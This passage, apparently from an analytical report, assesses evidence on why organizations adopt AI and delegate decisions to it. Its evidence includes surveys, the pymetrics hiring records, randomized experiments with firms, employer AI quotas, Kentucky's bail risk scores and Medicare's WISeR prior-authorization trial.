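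The survey numbers are weaker evidence than the interviews. Since consultants' influence is the only predictor of each pressure in the model, the four coefficients are simply correlations, and the influence could run the other way. For example, a department may hire consultants because its minister is pressing it to modernize. The survey also measured consultants' influence with a single statement, and 13% of the respondents were consultants or advisers.

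The link between the statement about consultants and normative pressure is partly an artefact of the questionnaire, because one of the three statements used to measure normative pressure also mentions consultants: employees regularly approach "third parties such as consultants, technology vendors, industry associations". This statement has a correlation of 0.33 with the one about consultants, while the two that do not mention consultants have correlations of only 0.10 and 0.15.

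Pressure from consultants did little to convince officials that AI was useful. Consultants' total effect on perceived benefits, summed across every path in the model, was 0.11, which was not significant at the 5% level. The path through citizens' demands, which Madan and Ashok describe as carrying the whole effect, contributes less than 0.03 of that (0.129 × 0.208). Several interviewees said that strict procurement rules and past experience with technology protected them from sales pitches. One said that most pilots were "little boutique experiments" that were celebrated and then disappeared. Adoption of this kind is very shallow and hands hardly any decisions to AI.

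However, the interviews do not independently confirm the survey. Of the interviewees, 39% had already answered the questionnaire. The interviewers also discussed the survey's results with the participants and asked them to explain the findings, and people are good at explaining a result once they have heard it.

### Chinese teachers who keep using AI

In China, where the government strongly promotes AI in schools, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 437 teachers for *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers' continuance*. All three pressures predicted whether teachers intended to keep using generative AI, with coefficients of 0.21 for mimetic pressure, 0.18 for normative and 0.12 for coercive. The coefficients were larger for how useful teachers found the tools (0.41) and how satisfied they were (0.36).

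Usefulness also made teachers more satisfied, so its total effect was 0.58 (0.41 + 0.47 × 0.36), much larger than that of any single pressure. But a teacher who scored one standard deviation higher on all three pressures would score 0.51 higher on intention, so the pressures together were nearly as important as usefulness. The order of the three pressures is less certain, because the gap between the coercive and mimetic coefficients could be due to chance. Judging by its reported significance, the coercive coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.06. The paper also describes its scale both as having seven points and as running from 1 to 5, which is a reason to be cautious about its other details.

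The teachers used AI mainly to prepare lessons and find ideas, and many of the 15 who gave interviews said they checked what it produced. They had adopted AI without letting it make decisions. One teacher said that colleagues sometimes tried AI because it was fashionable, but not all of them kept using it regularly. If so, peer pressure may do more to get people to start using AI than to keep them using it, and this would be hard to detect with a questionnaire about future intentions.

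Imitation seemed to matter in China but not in Canada, but the studies differ too much to say why. The Canadians answered for their organizations in 2022 and rated the benefits of AI, while the teachers in China answered for themselves several years later and reported what they intended to do. The statements used to measure imitation also came from different earlier studies.

### One respondent for cause and effect

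A more basic problem with both studies is that the same person rates the pressure and the outcome at the same sitting, so anything that affects how people fill in questionnaires can make the two look related. For example, some people agree with most statements, and AI enthusiasts may both notice more mentions of AI and expect more from it.

If pressure had no effect but a general tendency to agree accounted for 20% of the variation in each score, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.20, about the size of the largest pressure coefficient in either study. Including several pressures in one model removes some of this shared tendency, but not necessarily all of it. Madan and Ashok checked whether a single factor explained more than half of the variation in their survey answers, and it explained 30%. That rules out a questionnaire that measured only enthusiasm, but not a bias large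 enough to produce a coefficient of 0.2.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. An official who has spent a year on an AI project needs to justify it, and citizens' expectations are an acceptable reason to give. Teachers who like a tool may pay more attention to colleagues who use it.

Better questionnaires could avoid several of these problems. Researchers could ask a parent company what it requires and its subsidiary what it does, so that different people report the pressure and the response. They could interview managers before the organization buys an AI tool and return a year later to see how often staff overrule it. They could also ask about one decision, such as who chose last month's interview candidates, instead of "the use of AI". Until then, the coefficients are evidence of how people explain AI to themselves and to researchers, but only weak evidence of why organizations delegate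 decisions.

### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, the hiring-assessment company whose models produced the simulation that Fortune described. The records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of AI, cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

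Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples.

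The average position received 2,404 applications, and the models recommended about 58% of applications. At those rates, a recruiter would start with roughly 1,400 recommended applicants and 1,000 others. Someone or something else would still have to choose among the 1,400, but the tool could decide the outcome for the other 1,000. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because nobody could read that many applications. This assumption is reasonable, but their data include only the system's advice in millions of cases, so they do not know how recruiters used it or how often they overruled it.

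Applicants whom one model rejected were more likely to be rejected elsewhere. If four positions each rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. Among people who actually applied to four positions, 10% were. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected everywhere, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent at the same rejection rate. These comparisons are rough, since people who apply widely may choose more selective positions. But Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

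Different companies shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model could get exactly the same score twice. Far more often, the models differed but used the same information. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of the games were common to every position, so one poor set of results could count against someone for most of a year. A single entrance exam used by many universities would have a similar effect without any AI.

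Some applicants may also have been less suited to most of the jobs, in which case separate recruiters would have rejected many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict, which they take as a sign that the excess is distinctive to screening by one vendor. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that lead real employers to reject the same people. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the similarity is due to the shared vendor.

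The study is strong evidence that employers can reach similar decisions without watching each other, which supports part of the argument for algorithmic isomorphism. It offers no evidence about why the 156 employers hired pymetrics. They may have copied each other, followed consultants' advice or found that the games worked. The models' recommendations also differed. In the simulation, even the least recommended applicant was recommended by 52 of the 495 models.

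The records also show how overall figures can hide possible errors in individual positions. US guidelines treat a selection method as a possible source of discrimination if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% failed for Black applicants, and those positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A failure does not prove that a model chose badly or that an employer broke the law, but an employer that relied on the vendor's overall figures would not know there was anything to investigate.

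Vendors' records could also help explain why delegation spreads, since they could show which clients changed a model's settings and which stopped using it. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers' access ended in December 2025. The researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

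## Randomized experiments on whether firms follow their rivals

Questionnaires can't separate the pressure firms feel to adopt AI from their enthusiasm for it. Economists have addressed this by telling a random selection of firms how many of their rivals have adopted AI, then comparing those firms' plans with the plans of firms they told nothing. Three such experiments covered thousands of European firms, and a fourth tested different messages on managers in the United States and Britain. The evidence from all four is about AI investment and adoption, not the delegation of decisions.

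### How the experiments work

The researchers first ask each firm what share of similar firms have adopted a technology. They then tell a random half of the firms the share found in an earlier survey. Finally, they ask every firm what share of its rivals it expects to adopt the technology in future and what it plans to do itself. Because chance determines which firms are told, the two halves should be alike in wealth, enthusiasm and other respects. If the informed half plans to spend more on AI, the information is the likely reason.

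The researchers can make a more detailed comparison by using how wrong each firm's guess was. Suppose two furniture makers both guess that 10% of their rivals have invested in AI, when 30% have, and only one is told the true figure. The informed one then expects 8 percentage points more of its rivals to invest next year than the other does, and plans to put 4 points more of its budget into AI. That is a slope of 0.5, or half a point of budget for each extra point of rivals expected to invest. A furniture maker that had guessed 30% would have learned nothing and should not change its plans. The researchers combine comparisons like this across firms with large, small and negative errors.

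Unlike the simple comparison of the two halves, the slope relies on the assumption that the figure affects a firm's plans only by changing what the firm expects of its rivals. If the figure also makes AI seem more urgent to managers for some other reason, the slope will be too steep.

### AI investment in twelve countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without borders?*, added an experiment to a regular survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission. In late 2025, senior executives at 3,316 firms in twelve countries guessed what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI by that June, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. Their average guess for domestic rivals was 16%, 14 points below the survey's own count, and they underestimated the foreign share by 7 points. Interviewers then gave half of the executives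 the survey's figures for both.

| Average answer | Firms told nothing | Firms told the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of domestic rivals expected to invest in AI in the next year | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of rivals in Germany, France and Italy expected to do so | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of the firm's own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

All three differences are too large to put down to chance. The information, two numbers given in an interview, raised the share of investment that firms planned to spend on AI by about a fifth, which is a large effect for such a small intervention.

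Only the domestic figure seems to have affected firms' plans. Each extra point in the expected share of domestic investors raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90. The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.22, which could be chance, and the data rule out a positive effect much above 0.09. This difference also counts against the explanation that executives who have just heard a large number tend to give a large number in reply. If that were the whole explanation, a large foreign figure should have raised their answers too.

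The response came mainly from firms that already used AI. Hearing the true figure raised their planned AI share by 0.175 points for each point by which they had underestimated their domestic rivals, compared with 0.022 points among firms that used no AI. The non-users also barely changed their forecasts of what domestic rivals would do, so they may have distrusted the domestic figure or thought it was irrelevant to them. The information had no clear effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all.

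The figure of 0.57 relates a share of a budget to a share of firms, so it should not be used as the *b* in the multiplier for strategic complements, where it would turn an initial push of 10 points into 23. If all hundred firms in an industry raise AI from 8% to 10% of their investment, the share of firms that invest in AI is still 100%, and their rivals have nothing new to respond to.

The study does include an estimate in the right units. Each extra percentage point in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest raised the chance that it planned to invest at all by 0.54 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 1.31. At the bottom of that range, firms' reactions to each other would slightly dampen a push towards AI, and at the top they would amplify it until something else stopped it. The experiment therefore shows that firms respond to their domestic rivals,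 but not how much those responses would amplify the spread of AI.

### Robots and AI in Italy

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms guessed what share of similar firms used robots or AI, and the half who weren't told the true share guessed almost 25 percentage points too low on average. Telling firms the true share raised the share of rivals they expected to use either technology by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

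It also raised the share of firms that planned to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%, an increase of 6.7 percentage points. The estimated effects on plans to use AI were close to zero and not statistically significant, with an increase of 2.1 points for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, and a decrease of 0.2 points for generative AI. But the 90% confidence intervals extend to increases of 7.4 and 5.1 points, respectively, so the information may have had a modest effect on plans to use AI too.

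Cullen and colleagues suggest that rivals' robots seem more urgent because most firms with robots use them extensively, while most firms with AI are still experimenting. A simpler explanation may be that the message gave one figure for robots and AI together, and manufacturers took it as news about robots.

The result for robots is also less certain than it looks. If the information had no effect on any of the three technologies, and the three tests were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance of at least one result this strong. The increase was 11.2 points among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most and 3.4 points among the rest, as expected if the information caused it, but that difference could also be due to chance. The paper's February 2026 revision puts the slope for robots at 0.704. This figure compares firms with firms, but it includes rivals that use only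 AI among those a firm is responding to.

The ECB and Bank of Italy results on AI seem to conflict because the two experiments measured different outcomes. Executives in the ECB survey said how much of their investment would go to AI, while the Italian firms said whether they would use it. Neither experiment found a clear effect on whether firms would use AI or invest in it at all. Together, the results suggest that news about rivals leads firms that already use AI to spend more on it, but they don't show whether such news leads other firms to adopt it.

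### Telling firms that AI works

If firms adopt AI because it improves performance, telling them about its benefits should change their plans. Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) tested this in a large survey of German firms, along with the effect of telling firms about their rivals' use of AI. The plan registered in *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024) was to tell about 2,000 firms that studies had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, tell another 2,000 how common AI was in their industry, and tell a further 2,000 nothing.

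The messages made firms think AI was more productive but left them as uncertain about it as before. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions. This is stronger evidence than a stated plan, because firms had time to find out what AI cost and change their minds. But the finding applies only to some of the firms, and it concerns adoption rather than the delegation of decisions to AI.

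In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) found that a message about performance had much less effect. They recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through an online panel in November 2025 and showed each of them one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarized research on AI's productivity benefits, another summarized research on the jobs it might displace, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. None mentioned how many rivals had adopted AI.

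The productivity video did not change managers' average intention to adopt AI or argue for it at work, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This is probably because most of the managers were already persuaded: more than 70% had a positive view of AI, and nearly three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams seldom used it, the video increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations. The firms in Menkhoff's study received their information in mid-2024, when it was probably new to more of them. The lack of an average effect in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that managers don't care whether AI works.

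The video about jobs had a large effect, lowering managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of those who watched it scored below the average of the group that saw neutral facts. They also planned to employ fewer people, so they were not simply choosing staff over software. This result fits poorly with all four explanations for the spread of delegation, and is a reminder that the managers who carry out a firm's plans have views and interests of their own. But the managers answered shortly after watching the video, and the effect may not have lasted.

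### Keeping up with rivals or learning from them

The experiments show that news about rivals affects firms' plans, but they were not designed to show whether firms are keeping up with those rivals or learning from them.

The weak response to foreign firms fits both explanations. Domestic firms are usually closer competitors, and because they operate under similar laws, in the same language and with similar customers, their choices are a better guide to what would work at home. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that firms copy those they most admire. In every country, firms believed, often wrongly, that AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, yet they did not follow those countries' firms. They could still be copying domestic firms for legitimacy if the investors, customers and officials whose approval they need compare them only with each other.

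Both bank studies compared markets to try to separate the motives. A monopolist can learn from similar firms elsewhere but has no rival to keep up with. So if firms respond in order to keep up, the response should be weaker in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales. In the ECB experiment, the slope was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, as predicted. But in the Italian experiment, the effect on robots was slightly larger in more concentrated markets.

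Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. In the ECB data, the slopes differ by 0.39, with a standard error of roughly 0.43. The underlying figures further weaken the case for the competition explanation. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic rivals, the information raised their planned AI share by nearly the same amount in less concentrated markets (0.144 points) as in more concentrated ones (0.135 points). The slopes differ because each is the change in plans divided by the change in forecasts, and the information shifted forecasts only about half as much in the less concentrated markets. Baumann and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unreliable because the size of that smaller shift is uncertain.

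More data might not help much, because market concentration is a poor measure of rivalry. Two supermarkets in a small town may watch each other closely, while a plumber with five hundred competitors may ignore nearly all of them.

The German experiment offers more direct clues to both motives. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that had not yet adopted it became more optimistic about their own business, seemingly because they took their rivals' adoption as a sign of what AI could do for them. If they had mainly feared losing customers to better-equipped rivals, they should have become more pessimistic. Menkhoff also links later adoption to increases in firms' estimates of AI's productivity, which fits learning better than keeping up with rivals. But the productivity message contributed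 to those increases, so this link does not show how much firms learned from their rivals alone.

A clearer test would vary what firms hear about their rivals' results. Researchers could tell every firm that 30% of its rivals use a screening tool, and tell a random half of the firms that those rivals saw no improvement in the people they hired. Only firms that copy rivals to learn what works should then lose interest in the tool.

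### Firms underestimate the crowd

Most firms in both bank studies underestimated how many others use AI. They should have overestimated it if they were buying AI mainly because they thought everyone else had it. The Italian answers are especially hard to explain as simple hype. Firms in the uninformed half expected only 19% of their rivals to use AI or robots by 2027, yet 52% of these firms planned to use generative AI themselves. Most of these planned adopters presumably thought they would adopt before most of their rivals.

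How far firms underestimated their rivals' adoption of AI depends on which count is right. The ECB experiment counted a firm as an investor if it had ever put money into AI, but executives may have had something more substantial in mind. Some of the figures also came from very few firms. Finnish construction companies with at least 50 employees were told that 75% of their peers had invested, based on eight answers. Cullen and colleagues cite an EU survey in which only 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. By that measure, the 16% that executives in the ECB survey guessed was about right, if slightly high.

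This does not rule out every kind of hype. A firm can copy one famous company, or a case study in a consultant's slides, while believing few of its rivals have done the same. It may also overestimate what AI can do without thinking AI is popular.

The wrong guesses also matter for cascade and threshold models, which usually assume that each firm can see what the others have done. A firm that would adopt once 20% of its rivals had done so will hold back if it thinks the share is 16%, even when it is really 30%. Better information about rivals could therefore speed up adoption. Baumann and colleagues recommend campaigns to make firms more aware of their peers' investment, as a cheap way to increase it. A campaign that publicized only the number of adopters would give firms more reason to follow each other without showing them whether the tools work.

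### From investment plans to decisions

A firm's AI budget is a poor measure of how many decisions it delegates. One firm might spend a tenth of its investment on software that drafts emails, while another might use a cheap subscription service to reject all its unsuitable applicants. In the ECB survey, 30% of firms used no AI, 32% used it very infrequently, and only 9% reported significant use. Even that 9% may have left every decision to people.

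Firms may also not carry out their plans. In *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the Bank of Italy researchers registered their intention to ask some of the same firms a year later whether they had adopted AI. The firms' answers would show whether the information had a lasting effect on adoption, but not whether staff overruled the software.

Firms may respond differently to news about delegation than to news about investment. Employers have less reason to advertise that nobody reads the applications their software rejects than to advertise that they use AI, which sounds modern. Some of their rivals may think that fully automatic rejection is normal when it is rare. In the ECB experiment, the few firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals' investment tended to plan less of their own after learning the true figure. Employers who overestimate how common automatic rejection is might likewise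 become more cautious if they learned the true figure. Researchers would first need to produce that figure, because the surveys behind these experiments counted only which firms had bought, used or planned to use the technology.

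## What happens when employers and governments require the use of AI

The evidence so far suggests that mandates readily increase the use of AI but often leave decisions with the people who already made them. Some employers give employees a monthly quota of AI queries, and Medicare will not pay some American doctors until a company that uses AI has reviewed the claim. These employees and doctors have less choice than an executive who hears that 30% of rivals have invested in AI and can ignore the news.

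Coercive pressure, in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, comes from outside an organization, so an employer that orders its staff to use AI is exercising ordinary authority instead. The order can explain why AI spreads within the organization, but not why the employer wanted it. Managers may have seen it work, copied a competitor or obeyed a parent company. Employers' mandates are still useful evidence about outside coercion, because organizations usually respond to a demand from a government or customer by instructing their staff, and the instruction changes decisions only if staff follow it.

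### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on a usage mandate, an employer's rule that staff must use AI, comes from a Chinese medical device maker. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed the text and time of every query the firm's staff sent to an internal AI assistant. The firm opened the assistant to its sales, research, support and administrative staff on March 1, 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60.

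By the end of March, only 14.8% of these employees had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once received a warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

In April another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and 9.1% more followed in May. The firm imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group. Some employees would presumably have tried the tool in its second month without a quota, but probably not as many as 31.2%. Even with the quota, about 40% of employees had not sent a query by the end of June.

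Those who did use the assistant mostly stopped when they reached the target. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. People who use a tool only when it helps them have no reason to stop at a round number. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month, as people rushed to fill their quotas. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as low quality because they were unrelated to work or repeated a query the same person had already sent that month.

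In July, after employees complained that the quota took too much time, headquarters cut it to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 adopted the new quota in July, eight adopted it later in the year and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December. Gong and colleagues used these differences in timing to measure the cut's effect.

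Suppose employees at a branch that switches to the lower quota in July send 100 queries each in June and 65 in July, while those at a branch that keeps the old quota go from 90 to 85. The drop of 5 at the second branch is attributed to something that affected both branches in July, perhaps holidays, and the other 30 of the 35 queries lost at the first branch are attributed to the lower quota. The study makes this comparison across all the branches and months. The comparison would be misleading if AI use had already been changing differently at the branches that switched, but the two groups of branches had similar staff and similar AI use beforehand, and their trends did not differ noticeably before the switch.

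| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −40 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −32 to −20 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −12 to +6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +13% |

The total number of queries fell by 30% of the average, and about 90% of the fall came from low-quality queries. An executive who saw only the totals would have mistaken this for a serious setback in the firm's use of AI. The quota may also have sustained some useful work. The interval for work-related queries includes a loss of 12 a month, and the estimated loss grew when Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend. However, the number of queries most closely tied to the employee's job rose.

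The rise in sales is less certain. The estimate comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and saved time can hardly explain all of it. Even at three minutes each, 29 queries take less than an hour and a half a month, or under 1% of working time. The end-of-month rush may have hurt sales more than the lost time alone would suggest if it fell on the days when salespeople close their deals. The study also compares a high quota with a lower one, so it cannot show whether the firm would have done better with no quota.

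The study reveals little about delegation because its logs record what people asked, not what they did with the answers. In the branches that later switched, about 91% of queries before the change were requests for information or advice, and about 7% were requests for the assistant to produce something. A technician who asks which component is faulty and replaces it without checking has delegated a decision, but the log would look the same if she had ignored the answer.

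Headquarters had introduced the quota with a formal order and penalties, but relaxed it in July with a memo that local managers could overlook. The memo did not reach 15 branches. If a firm reverses a mandate by sending a memo that withdraws an AI tool from some decision, it may find half a year later that a third of its branches still rely on the tool.

### Token quotas and the retreat from them

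In early 2026 several American technology companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. They measured use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) describes how Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by token use, while Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Most of these measures were contests and incentives rather than formal quotas like the Chinese firm's, but they also rewarded employees for using more AI.

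Companies began to pull back within months. By mid-June Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards. Uber had capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, soon after a senior executive there said the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the other companies that capped staff use. In August Microsoft introduced its own limits, as Moore reports in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*, some Microsoft employees had been spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month. The median was about $300, but it came from a small share of the workforce.

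These reversals give only limited support to the performance explanation. Firms dropped a practice that cost more than it seemed to bring in, but that practice was rewarding greater use of AI, not using AI at all. Several firms changed course in the same summer, which does not show that each had weighed the results. They may have copied each other again, or the same rising prices may have hit them all. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. A firm that pays $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers already spends $4 million a month.

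The companies in these reports are also unusual because they sell AI services (Amazon and Microsoft) or the chips that run them (Nvidia), so heavy use by their own staff also advertises their products. A hospital or an insurer doesn't have this reason to reward heavy use.

The retreat on token use was easy because somebody has to approve the bill every month. The Chinese firm likewise acted on complaints about lost time, without reviewing what employees had asked the assistant. Wrong answers from AI were reportedly not the reason managers changed course in either case. A tool that rejects good applicants at a few cents each doesn't run up a bill large enough to make anyone investigate, so the speed of the retreat on tokens is weak evidence of how quickly employers would reverse an unsafe delegation.

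### Kentucky's judges and the risk score

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether to require bail money first. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm for this since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*.

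Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* reports that the law required judges to consider the scores when they first set bond, whereas consulting them had previously been optional. The law also made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge could depart from that default in any case but had to give a reason.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 because, Stevenson said, "Judges were going back to their prior ways."

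The reform had even less effect on who stayed in jail. An opinion article in The Hill describes a small fall in the detention rate that faded over time. Both results can be true because some of the defendants who were no longer required to post money bail could have paid it and gone home anyway. Counting judges' orders would therefore have made the reform look more successful than counting prisoners.

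Even the initial change may have had little to do with the algorithm. The law required judges to consider a score and set a default decision for when the score was low. Judges might have responded in much the same way if the legislature had set that default for everyone charged with a minor offence, without using a score. The sudden change across the state shows that the law mattered, but not how much of the effect came from the score and how much from the default.

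In Kentucky, the risk score seems to have lost influence over judges. They saw each defendant's case, had made such decisions for years without having to heed a score, and could return to their old practice by writing down a reason. The requirement to "consider" a score is also almost impossible to enforce, since nobody can observe whether a judge has done so. *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in Kentucky and in Virginia, which adopted risk assessment statewide in 2002, ignored the recommendations. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), an American Judges Association post that introduced Stevenson's paper, complained instead that for some the tools had become a substitute for judgment.

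Similar tools have had different effects elsewhere. The Hill's article credits risk assessment with contributing to a dramatic fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey, while in Lucas County, Ohio, detention rose after the county adopted it. It is therefore hard to predict from adoption alone even which way decisions will change.

Kentucky's defendants lost most of the score's benefit in the drift back if it predicts risk better than judges do, but the judges protected them if it predicts risk worse. Simulations suggest that algorithms could improve bail decisions considerably, but the simulations assume that judges would follow the recommendations. The drift shows only that the state had not irreversibly delegated the decision.

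### Orders to federal agencies

The US government has ordered its own agencies to use more AI without telling them which decisions to hand over to it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs agencies to remove barriers to AI and to name a chief AI officer who will promote it. The larger agencies had 180 days to write a public strategy. This order falls between an employer's instruction and outside coercion because the agencies all belong to one executive branch, but each has its own staff and legal duties and depends on OMB when it requests money.

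The same memorandum sets rules for agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum safeguards, plan how to stop using a system that performs badly, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risk enough. These duties address much of what makes delegation unsafe, but their value depends on how many systems agencies classify as high-impact.

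In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring do not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that this includes AI that evaluates applicants. The rules for high-impact AI therefore do not require agencies to test these tools before using them, assess their impact or monitor them for harm. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious". OPM also argued that failure to adopt AI might be making federal hiring slower and worse.

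OPM's reasoning depends on whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. In OPM's view, it generally does not if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, because the review provides its own justification for the decision. The rule is sensible when the review really happens. But an official who carefully reads only the top 30 of 400 ranked applications can truthfully claim to have reviewed everyone on the shortlist, although no person has considered the other 370. Reading all 400 with equal care would make the review independent, but the ranking would then save very little time.

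Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step but objected to this part. A tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job. Anex-Ries added that other agencies had used similar logic and often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make a decision.

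Other recent changes also favour speed. In June a presidential memorandum pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of national security systems. In October FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) described a new provision that lets Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including its prohibitions. Under M-25-21, agencies' chief AI officers are also supposed to promote AI, which gives this officer a reason to grant waivers.

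This is good evidence that agencies are under coercive pressure to adopt AI, but it does not show how many decisions they have delegated to it. An agency can satisfy the order by publishing a strategy and using a chatbot to draft emails, or it can let software choose which job applicants to interview. OPM's guidance makes it easier to use software this way but does not require it.

### Medicare's trial in six states

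Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, has gone much further. Traditional Medicare seldom required doctors to ask for approval before a procedure. Since January 2026, a trial called WISeR has changed this for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors can either ask one of six private companies for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited the companies to use AI and plans to continue the trial until the end of 2031.

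The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the plan for the trial to Congress, and that the plan "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Other contractors still pay or deny the claims but have to follow the companies' findings. The companies volunteered, but GAO called the doctors' participation "largely involuntary" because their only choice is when the review takes place.

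This delegates decisions to companies, but it doesn't establish how far the companies have delegated them to AI. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on every denial, though apparently not on approvals. That clinician might examine each file from scratch or accept nearly everything the software recommends. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, and that neither CMS nor Humata, one of the companies, would disclose how Humata's works.

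The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so they gain from denials but not from approvals. CMS limits this incentive by paying nothing for denials that patients overturn on appeal and by reducing a company's pay for poor quality scores. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company makes 1,000 justified denials and then adds 200 unjustified ones that nobody successfully appeals. If every denial averts the same spending, even a 10% cut leaves the company with the pay for 1,080 denials. The payment formula does not deter a company from doing this, though professional standards, the clinicians' review and the threat of losing the contract may.

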